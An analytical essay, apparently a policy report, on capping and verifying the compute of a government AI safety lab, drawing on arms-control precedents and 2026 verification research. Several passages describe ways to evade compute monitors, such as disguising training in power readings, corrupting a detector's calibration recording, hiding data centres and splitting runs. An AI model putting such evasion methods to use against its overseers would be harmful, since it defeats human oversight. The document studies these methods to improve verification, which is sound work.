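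| | Today | After two years at 3× a year | After two years at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's equivalent of a 10²⁵ FLOP run | 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Time for 10,000 chips to match today's 5 × 10²⁶ run | 4 years | 161 days | 40 days |
| Time for 100,000 chips to match it | 145 days | 16 days | 4 days |

The faster rate is an assumption, included to show how much the answer depends on a number that nobody knows well. Progress is also uneven. In the same study, Ho and others attribute a 7.2-fold saving, or nearly two years of average progress, to a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models). A government that sets a five-year cap accepts the risk that a similar jump will happen in that time. However, the lab benefits only from methods it knows about, and companies keep many of theirs secret, though the lab might learn them by hiring from industry.

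How much this should worry a rival depends on what it fears. If it fears one particular ability, such as breaking into power grids without human help, a fixed cap protects it less each year. If it fears falling behind, it will compare the lab with its own companies, which are also using better methods. A lab with a fixed cap would be falling behind those companies even as its models improved.

The lab can also do more computing outside the part of training that the cap counts, for example in reinforcement learning, which is later training on tasks that a program can mark. Much of this computing produces the model's attempts at the tasks, so a rule that counts only the first stage of training, or only the changes to the weights, could miss most of it. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for such later training, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.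 Many models also give better answers when they compute for longer, which limits on training do not restrict. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of the first training stage as a rough proxy for risk and think that governments may eventually have to restrict later training and use as well.

The cheapest way for a lab to get around a training limit is to start from somebody else's model. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A lab could download it, train it further with 10²³ FLOP and truthfully report a run of that size, though about fifty times as much computing would have gone into the resulting model. A lab could also use distillation, training its model on a stronger model's answers, to gain some of that model's ability without paying to train it.

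*Keep the Future Human* counts a modified model's original training, its further training and any computing used to prepare the data. For a distilled model, it also counts the training of the stronger model that taught it. This is sensible, but it requires figures that companies often keep private. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule would also prevent a safety lab from making even the smallest change to a commercial model that had taken 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, although modifying such models is a normal way of studying them. The lab could avoid this by reporting inherited computing separately from its own and accepting a limit on each. *Keep the Future Human* does not count trial models that researchers make and then discard. A safety lab that copied this exemption could do a great deal of uncounted training, so the lab's yearly total would have to include discarded models.

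A cap on training is worth less if the government keeps buying chips while observing it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier development when one is six months ahead. Both continue to double their computing power every six months. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the frozen frontier. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months because it would have sixteen times as much computing power, even though neither country's models had improved.

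In Gan's example, the agreement is no longer worth keeping after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating would then cost more than cooperation was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out a deal from the start. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts, but the same mechanism applies to a safety lab that promises small runs while stockpiling chips. A cap on chips would prevent the lab from doing this, but it wouldn't stop companies in the same country from buying more.

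### What a cap costs the research

The most serious objection to any of these caps is that the lab may need the computing power it gives up. A lab with a cap low enough to reassure rivals could not train the models Samuel Hammond wanted, which would be far beyond what companies can build. If some dangerous behaviour appears only in models larger than the cap allows, companies will produce it first and the government will find out afterwards.

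A smaller lab could still do a lot of useful work. With 10,000 chips, it could make more than a hundred runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. It might plant hidden faults in some of the models, or train the same model in many slightly different ways to find out which one made it deceptive. For experiments like these, a hundred medium-sized models are probably more informative than one very large one. Gan assumes, without having measured it, that half of safety researchers' normal rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half rises only with the square root of their share of computing power. If that is roughly right, a tight cap would slow research by a much smaller proportion than it cut computing power. But findings from medium-sized models may not hold for much larger ones.

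The lab could also study the largest models without training them, by arranging access with the companies that made them. It would then depend on those companies, as existing government institutes do, and a state lab is supposed to avoid that dependence.

A cap also has a safety benefit, because a weaker model can do less damage if researchers lose control of it. This gives both the public at home and foreign governments a reason to want a cap.

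### Changing the cap over time

Since no fixed number will suit both the research and the rival for long, the government could announce in advance when and how it will revise the cap. Belfield says regulatory thresholds should rise so that they continue to cover only a few frontier systems. The government would instead have to lower a safety lab's cap to keep the lab's absolute capabilities about level. At a threefold yearly improvement, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would need to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ within two years. Researchers at the lab would probably dislike this, since their models would fall further behind those the public was using.

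Alternatively, the government could index the cap to the frontier. It might promise that the lab's largest training run will never exceed a tenth of the largest that any company has disclosed, and that the lab's share of the country's AI chips will not rise. The lab would stay useful, and a rival afraid of falling behind would know that the lab was not in the lead. But an indexed cap has no upper limit. Belfield reports a projection that the largest run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-4. A lab limited to a tenth of that could train a model with a thousand times as much computation as GPT-4 without breaking the promise. The index would also depend on companies reporting their runs honestly, and a government that wanted a higher cap could encourage them to train larger models.

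The most defensible arrangement is probably an indexed limit on runs plus a fixed limit on hardware speed, which the government could raise only after long public notice. Finke suggests four months' notice for a country that wants to withdraw from an international AI agreement, because somebody has built a frontier data centre in that time. Four months is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. A safety lab's notice period could be longer, because its government would not normally be responding to an emergency. Notice given before the lab orders chips is more useful to a rival than notice given before the lab uses them, because the rival also gets the construction time.

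A cap also needs some basis for deciding when to revise it. Finke compares several options, including a fixed expiry date and the judgment of an expert council, and recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for loosening the limit. A simple expiry date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed. An expert council could consider the danger itself, but governments may disagree with its conclusions or resent its power. A government that set a unilateral cap would keep the decision for itself, which is quicker but less reassuring to rivals.

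### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, contains the closest existing model for a capped safety lab. It bans chemical weapons, but countries still need small amounts of nerve agents and similar poisons to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. The convention lists the most dangerous of these chemicals in Schedule 1. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the rules a country must follow to make them.

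The convention lets a country use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The country may never hold more than one tonne of them in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. With a few small exceptions, it must do all its production at a "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, the combined volume of all vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously.

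The host government must send the convention's secretariat the exact location, an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams at least 180 days before a new facility opens, and must give the same notice of any planned change. Each year it reports how much of each chemical the facility made, used and stored, and for what purpose. Before the next year begins, it also reports what it expects the facility to make and why. Inspectors check the vessels on their first visit. They then use regular inspections and on-site instruments to confirm that the declared quantities are correct and that the total is below a tonne.

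The limits support one another. If the vessels' contents are about as dense as water, 500 litres weighs about half a tonne, so a facility that respected the equipment limit could exceed the annual limit after a few batches. Inspectors therefore need to check quantities as well. But because the vessels are small, a government that expelled the inspectors would still have no factory for making chemical weapons on a military scale. A safety lab could copy this by limiting its chips (the vessels), its yearly FLOP (the annual production) and the number of dangerous models it keeps (the stock), all at one declared site.

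The exceptions are useful too. A country may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes at one other approved facility. Medical and research laboratories that each make less than 100 grams a year don't have to declare anything, provided the work is not for protective purposes. AI researchers would need a similar exemption, or the lab would have to report thousands of trivial experiments. Scher and colleagues suggest one in their plan, which requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP.

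The Chemical Weapons Convention could set its cap at one tonne because that amount is enough for protection and far too little for war. A gram of nerve agent is enough to test a gas mask, while the United States and Russia each declared tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons when they joined. There is probably no amount of computing power that would reassure a rival in the same way. Safety researchers may need a model close to the frontier, and a military could copy that model's weights as often as it liked.

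The convention also bans large-scale production of Schedule 1 chemicals everywhere else in the country. Commercial AI companies face no such ban, so a cap on a safety lab alone would leave their computing power unlimited.

A limit that many governments have agreed on can also be slow to change. Governments first amended the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect. According to the *Declarations Handbook* (2022) of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the amendment added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. If the number of FLOP needed for a given model fell to a third of its previous level every year for 22 years, it would fall by a factor of about 30 billion.

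### The Iran nuclear deal

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how to organise a capped facility, but Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, China and four other powers is a better guide to choosing the cap. Its negotiators started with a breakout time, meaning the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, and worked backwards to the limits. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), by a former US nuclear official, the American team had instructions to extend the breakout time from weeks to one year and keep it there for at least a decade.

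Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion, by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Experts measure the effort in separative work units, and making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, calculated how quickly Iran could have made that much before the deal. Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges of one model, the latest of which could each do about one unit a year. They would need six to seven months starting from natural uranium, but only three starting from Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium, since much of the work was already done.

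The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges. If each did one unit of work a year, together they would take just under a year to do 5,000 units. The real calculation was more complicated, because some machines did less than one unit and Iran could keep a small stock of enriched uranium. The former official compares the variables to sliders, because negotiators could allow more stored material if they allowed fewer machines. They settled on a stock of 300 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67%, and the oldest type of centrifuge.

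As with a training run, the calculation divides the total work by the number of machines multiplied by the output of each. The stock of partly enriched uranium resembles stored model weights, which would give a lab a head start on a new run. The deal's negotiators also had to consider better centrifuges. When the main terms became public in April 2015, the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* argued that the final text should specify total enrichment capacity, not just the number of centrifuges. The same reasoning favours a cap on combined chip speed.

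A government that tried to set an AI cap in this way would lack the most important number. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, but there is no comparable figure for AI. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a particularly dangerous model, and unlike the physics of uranium, the answer changes as methods improve. A government could still calculate how long its lab would need to match a particular commercial run, as in the example above, but it would have to repeat the calculation every year, and its rival might prefer a different target.

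Breakout time was an incomplete measure even for uranium. Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out that Iran would still have had to build the weapon and fit it to a missile, which would take several months or longer, and that no country was likely to break out for a single untested bomb. The measure also left out secret sites, where US intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to build a bomb than at its declared ones. A cap on declared machines does not limit secret ones, so the deal also gave inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites. A rival worried about a safety lab would likewise want to know whether it had hidden data centres.

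The limits were also temporary. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* lists ten years for the cap on centrifuges and fifteen for the caps on uranium stockpile and enrichment level. Specialists disagreed about the years in between. The Arms Control Association expected restrictions on advanced centrifuges to keep Iran's total capacity level in years 11 to 13. But the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would drop to four months by year 13, after the Associated Press obtained Iran's long-term enrichment plan, an unpublished part of the deal. A government that plans to raise its lab's cap on a schedule should publish that schedule, because a rival that discovers it later will assume the worst.

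The deal did not last long enough to test these forecasts. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. In May 2019 it announced that it would start to break them unless the remaining parties made up for the sanctions, and on 1 July it exceeded the limit on its stock, according to JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019). In September it stopped observing the restrictions on developing advanced centrifuges, according to Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA’s Nuclear Limits*, and in January 2020 it declared that no operational limits remained. By December 2020 its breakout time had fallen to three or four months, compared with two to three before the negotiations, according to Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021).

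The caps did some of what the negotiators wanted. After its first breach, Iran took about a year and a half to return to near its old position, and inspectors were still reporting what it had for much of that time. But a breakout time only gives other governments a chance to respond, and they did not use that chance to save the deal. The caps also did not protect Iran against the country that left first. A government might likewise abandon the cap on its safety lab because a rival had broken some other promise, even if it had never wanted a larger lab.

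Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began another war in late February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* that Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the first attack, and that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

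By then nobody outside Iran could confidently estimate its breakout time. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors could not verify the state or location of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran had also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but never let inspectors visit it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). To estimate a breakout time, other governments need a reliable count of both the centrifuges and the enriched uranium. The equivalents for an AI lab are its chips and its model weights.

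## Checking a cap from outside and inside the data centre

To check a declared cap, a rival needs to know how many chips the lab has, how heavily it uses them and for how long. Inspectors can count the chips, but their use is harder to verify. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that computations leave no physical trace, whereas inspectors at a nuclear plant can test how far uranium has been enriched. Inspectors therefore have to monitor computations as they run or reconstruct them from records. The most informative methods require the host to allow foreign equipment close to its machines.

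### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of how states could verify such agreements. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and was published as a RAND working paper without formal peer review. Applied to a safety lab with a cap, its scheme gives inspectors four things to confirm: the declared runs happened as described, those runs stayed within the limit, the lab's known machines did no undeclared work, and the government has no large undeclared cluster elsewhere. The first two test whether the declarations are correct, and the last two whether they are complete. The scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a host that wants to cheat will exploit that one.

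Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four points. One layer uses security functions inside AI chips. Two use devices separate from the chips: one uses taps that record the data passing between chips, and the other uses sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, cameras and financial records only as supplements, because each covers too little or is too easy for a determined state to evade.

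The following table lists the technical checks from the least to the most intrusive.

| Check | What it measures | What the host must reveal | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Nothing | In use |
| Electricity supply | Power drawn by the whole site | Meter readings | Meters exist; spotting training with them works in simulation |
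| Purchase records and chip counts | Number and type of chips | Orders, serial numbers, access to the halls | Possible now, but no international system |
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone moves or opens the machines | Video and regular access | Routine at nuclear sites |
| Traffic recorders | Data passing between machines | Samples or fingerprints of the data | Small pilots |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work gives the declared results | Code, data and weights, inside a sealed room | Small pilots |
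| Functions built into chips | Which software and models the chips run | Signed records from the chips | Basic versions on sale, probably not secure against states |

### From outside the fence

Governments and commercial firms already photograph data centres from space. The images show the size of a building, its electrical substation and its cooling equipment, and an infrared camera can show whether the site is giving off heat. But a rival can only guess at the number and type of chips inside, and the heat looks the same whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

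A state could also put a data centre underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of building. Baker and colleagues note that this carries its own risks, since few companies know how to build underwater data centres and their staff might reveal the project. Scher and Thiergart still advise governments to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

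Electricity is a more direct measure of activity. A site's power supply limits how many chips of a known type it can run at once, but it is a poor guide to how much training they do. According to Baker and colleagues, chips can achieve from below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the task, hardware and software. Their power use also varies with temperature, clock speed and the amount of data they move, so the same meter reading can correspond to quite different amounts of computing.

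A faster meter may reveal what kind of work a site is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange corrections, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. Chips that answer users' questions have no shared rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used a technique from sonar to follow this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. With only two readings a second, their program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

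Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the program. The best version of this method hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, the method also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. However, the researchers tested the program on simulated power readings, not real ones from a data centre, and other machinery with a similar cycle also triggers it.

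A more basic limitation of the method is that the safety lab has already said it trains models, so a rival learns nothing about the cap by detecting training there. Such a meter would be more useful at a second building that the lab says it uses only for testing finished models.

### Counting and sealing the chips

Scher and Thiergart think governments could send inspectors to count chips now, and install cameras to show that no chips leave, whereas most of the methods they survey need years of research. The number and type of chips give the lab's combined peak speed, so inspectors can tell whether the lab is keeping to a limit on hardware.

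Purchase records help to show whether the count is complete. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, so a tracking system could start at a small number of factories. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, using identification marks that are hard to fake. But millions of chips are already in use, and inspectors would have to trace those after the fact. Smuggled chips would have false paperwork or none. The United States would also start with an advantage over China, because it can demand sales records from American chip designers and China can't.

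Seals and cameras keep a count up to date between visits. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a server rack. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses tamper-evident cameras in nuclear plants, and commercial data centres have security cameras too. The agency's inspectors also check nuclear plants against their plans, starting during construction, to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres. None of these measures shows what the chips are computing, since a rack looks much the same on camera whatever they run.

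### A case of measurement error

Suppose a lab has declared a cap of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run. Inspectors have established that the lab has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that one run lasted 60 days. These figures are invented.

At full speed, the chips would do about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. At 30% utilisation, the run would have used about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the lab's cap. At 50%, it would have used about 2.6 × 10²⁵, which is 30% over the cap. The lab complied only if utilisation was no higher than about 39%, so an observer who knows only that it was between 30% and 50% can't tell whether the lab kept its promise.

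Better sensors would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, an undated plan for a trial on 16 chips, sets a target of estimating computing from power to within 10%. Even if inspectors could do that for 10,000 chips, an estimate between 1.8 and 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would leave them unsure whether the lab had exceeded its cap of 2 × 10²⁵. An honest lab that wanted to be certain of passing would have to stop at about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a fifth below the cap.

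The two sides could also disagree about what to count. Chips often repeat a calculation during training because storing the first result would take too much memory. If the lab repeats the entire prediction step, its chips do about eight operations per weight for each token, instead of the usual six. A run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the standard formula is then about 2.1 × 10²⁵ if every operation is counted. With a cap between those two figures, the lab would be under it by one definition and over it by the other, so the lab has to state in its declaration which definition it uses.

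Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could compare the hours the chips were active with the hours an efficient lab would have needed for the declared runs. Any large gap would need an explanation. For example, 10,000 chips running for 60 days provide 14.4 million chip-hours. If the lab declares a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the inspectors assume that a good team would achieve 50% utilisation, the run accounts for only 8.9 million of them. The other 5.5 million would be enough for a secret run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, but the lab's engineers might also just have been less efficient than the inspectors assumed. Baker and colleagues propose giving an inefficient lab technical help, which a government might hesitate to offer its main competitor.

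The host could avoid much of this dispute by choosing a limit that inspectors could check by counting chips. With 7,700 chips, the lab could not exceed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days even at 50% utilisation. Inspectors would still need to know when each run began and ended.

### Sensors beside the chips

Researchers have also put sensors on individual chips, where the signal is much clearer than at the site's main meter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200. Their classifier separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models it had not been trained on. They then disguised the training in four ways, and for three of these a strengthened detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training.

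*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses a classifier that takes readings from the chips' own counters. It reports perfect accuracy on undisguised work when the classifier had been trained on the same type of chip, but the task was harder on unfamiliar types. The host controls these counters, so a rival has less reason to trust them than its own meter.

Both studies taught a classifier what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current in an H200 GPU while it did only the declared work, which was answering questions and sitting idle. His monitor raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. He hid 188 short episodes of training among the declared work, and the monitor detected them all, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

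Kimpson showed that an operator could blind the monitor by secretly training a model while inspectors were making the original recording. The inspectors used 340 five-second samples to set the level at which the alarm would sound. Adding 18 samples of training, or a minute and a half, was enough for one kind of hidden training to escape detection completely. The monitor still raised no alarms on the declared work, so inspectors would have had no hint that it was broken. A test with ordinary, undisguised training did not expose the problem either.

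Kimpson used a model with 168 million weights on a single chip, and he did not test against an operator who adjusted the disguise after studying the detector. Like the site-wide meter, his method would be most useful on chips that the lab has set aside for testing.

### Recording traffic and repeating the work

For the chips that do train models, inspectors need a record of the work. One source is a network tap, which copies some of the data passing between machines so that inspectors can check later whether it fits the run that the lab declared. A tap exposes far more than a power meter does, including fragments of the model and its training data, so the host would want strict limits on who could analyse the copies.

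The amount of data is also a problem. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap between servers would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record random samples. The links between individual chips carry even more data, and tapping them would require redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the hardware. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to confirm from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program. Inspectors also can't use encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key.

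*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler device, placed where cables enter and leave the data centre. It would record the time and a hash of all the traffic, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data's contents. The host keeps the data and can later prove that it has not changed. Glass splitters would divide the optical signal, so neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. The device is still only a design, but according to the paper, a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

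Inspectors could also repeat parts of the declared computation. The lab would save its model's weights at regular intervals during a run. Afterwards, inspectors would pick some intervals at random, load the weights, data and code onto separate computers, and check whether training from one saved copy produced the next. The inspectors would supply and secure the computers, while the host would control everything that left the room, which ideally would be only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that combines this check with network taps and keeps the computers disconnected from any outside network.

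Inspectors can keep the work manageable by repeating a random sample of the intervals. If a share p of the intervals is false and they repeat n of them, the chance that they miss every false one is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 samples and 1% of the intervals false, that chance is about 5%, however large the run was. Suppose a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has 10,000 equal intervals. Repeating 300 of them takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 35 days on 500 of the chips in the earlier example at 40% utilisation. Dividing the run into 100,000 intervals cuts the time to three and a half days, but the lab then has to store 100,000 copies of the weights, each about a terabyte for a model with 500 billion weights.

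A successful repeat shows that the lab's records are consistent, but not that the lab did the work. A dishonest lab might invent the records of a harmless run to account for chips that were busy with something else. Inspectors can make a false record much harder to construct by checking that the starting weights and the order of the data were random. They can also check that the model has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on most recently. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. Inspectors also have to decide how large a difference to accept between the original run and the repeat, because chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice.

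### Functions built into chips

The most intrusive option is to make the lab's own chips record what they do. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to run only approved basic software, which could then sign a record of every computation. The record might show which model the chip had trained and with what code and data, and the software could prevent the lab from deleting the record. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data. Companies including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built versions of it or announced plans to. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

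These products protect customers from criminals and careless cloud companies. A state that owns the chips and can open them up is a much more dangerous opponent. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Updates usually can't fix hardware faults, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China and the United States would also each have to trust records signed by the other's chips.

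Some researchers want chips that enforce the rules as well as record their own activity. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue for "flexHEGs" (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which Ammann helped to develop. A secure processor would monitor the data going to and from each AI chip, block forbidden work, and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals under which a large run could start only after every party had signed its approval. That requirement would prevent the lab from exceeding its cap, but it would also let a rival block legitimate safety research.

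Estimates of when such chips could be ready vary widely. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that developers could probably design and test one version of flexHEGs in under two years, then add it to existing chips. The experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted gave answers ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

### Pilots in 2026

Demand for these tools grew during 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss repeated computation, physical sensors and confidential computing. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, they asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were requesting research and did not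 specify which limits the tools should check.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200 chips. It also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. The firm has a commercial interest in verification, so its optimism about the field needs independent support.

In a trial, the start-up Lucid Computing is fitting two servers, with eight H100 chips each, with devices that check where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. The servers are in a government-funded research institute in Europe. The institute's own specialists will attack the system however they choose, including by trying to falsify the power readings and send data out through hidden channels. Lucid will not see their test plan in advance, and it has agreed to publish the results even if they are bad.

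The plan gives no results yet, and Lucid says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Lucid does not know how to extend the design from two servers to 100,000 chips. It cites a progress report by Amodo which found that several necessary parts, including security for the computers that repeat the work, were behind schedule, and that outside test attacks on repeated computation had not started. A government that wanted to open a safety lab to verification in 2027 could therefore promise chip counts, seals, cameras and power meters with some confidence, but could offer traffic recording and repeated computation only as an experiment.

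### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about a similar problem for well over a decade. On 3 July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified the treaty at the time, but in 1976 both said they would respect the limit.

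Each side estimated the size of the other's tests from the shaking that reached distant seismometers:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The values of a and b depend on the rock. Seismic waves lose more energy under the American test site in Nevada than under the old, hard rock of the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Commonly used values are 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. A Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would therefore produce a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would estimate the explosion at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

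American specialists knew the two sites differed but disagreed about how large a correction to make. In January 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that some Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Many seismologists thought the evidence was consistent with the Soviet Union keeping to the limit, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment agreed in 1988. The treaty's original protocol would have helped, because it required each side to report the yields of two past tests in each distinct area of its test sites. But this exchange depended on ratification, and the Americans would have had to take the Soviet figures on trust.

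In 1988 the two governments let each other measure a nuclear test directly, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists attended an explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists attended one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and electrical pulses showed how quickly the cable was getting shorter, so they could calculate the speed of the shock wave and from that the size of the explosion. Seismometers recorded the same explosions from far away, so each side could compare distant readings with a yield it had measured itself.

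The experiment showed that rivals could make sensitive measurements at each other's nuclear test sites, and it gave the Americans a much better basis for interpreting Soviet tests. It also helped negotiators complete a new protocol in June 1990, which allowed on-site measurement of any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. But one explosion could not calibrate every part of every Soviet site, and the cable method worked only if the host announced a test in advance and let the other side drill beside it. The treaty came into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed and less than two months after the last Soviet nuclear test.

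A government with a safety lab could arrange something similar. It would train a model of known size while both sides measured the power used, which would show how power relates to FLOP on those machines. Kimpson's corrupted recordings suggest that inspectors should control the work during this calibration rather than accept the host's description of it. They would also have to repeat the calibration often because new chips or better software can change the relationship within months, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same.

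The treaty's negotiators also allowed for honest mistakes. Weapon designers could not predict yields exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A safety lab has less excuse, since it can count its own operations and stop a run on time. But its rival will still be uncertain about measurements near the limit, so it would be sensible to agree in advance on how to handle them. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

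### Undeclared sites and private companies

Large violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty were easier to detect than violations of a cap on computing would be. An explosion well above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit would show up on seismometers around the world wherever it took place, so the argument was almost entirely about whether reported yields were correct. A training run in a secret data centre sends no such signal abroad, so even perfect monitoring of a safety lab would not show inspectors whether the government had another one.

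Improving the checks at the lab itself has limited value if a government can train models at a secret site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors would catch a training run above the cap 95% of the time at the lab and 20% of the time at a secret site. A government that wanted to cheat would use the secret site, so raising the detection rate at the lab to 99% would make no difference. The government could also divide a forbidden run among several smaller clusters. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may therefore have to monitor groups of as few as 5,000 chips.

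Tracking chips from the factory is probably the best technical way to narrow the gap, because a secret site needs thousands of them. Tracking becomes more useful over time, as older, untracked chips wear out or become outdated. Financial audits and records from suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment could also help. None of these methods would catch a government that had already stockpiled chips in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their survey of controls, so it doesn't show whether a state could get round tracking by using large numbers of those chips.

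People may notice what instruments miss. Baker and colleagues found that developers named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, not counting the people who built the data centres. Even a few employees willing to talk could expose a secret project of that size. Inspectors could encourage them with anonymous reporting channels, rewards and regular private meetings. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small group of carefully vetted staff, and such a project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

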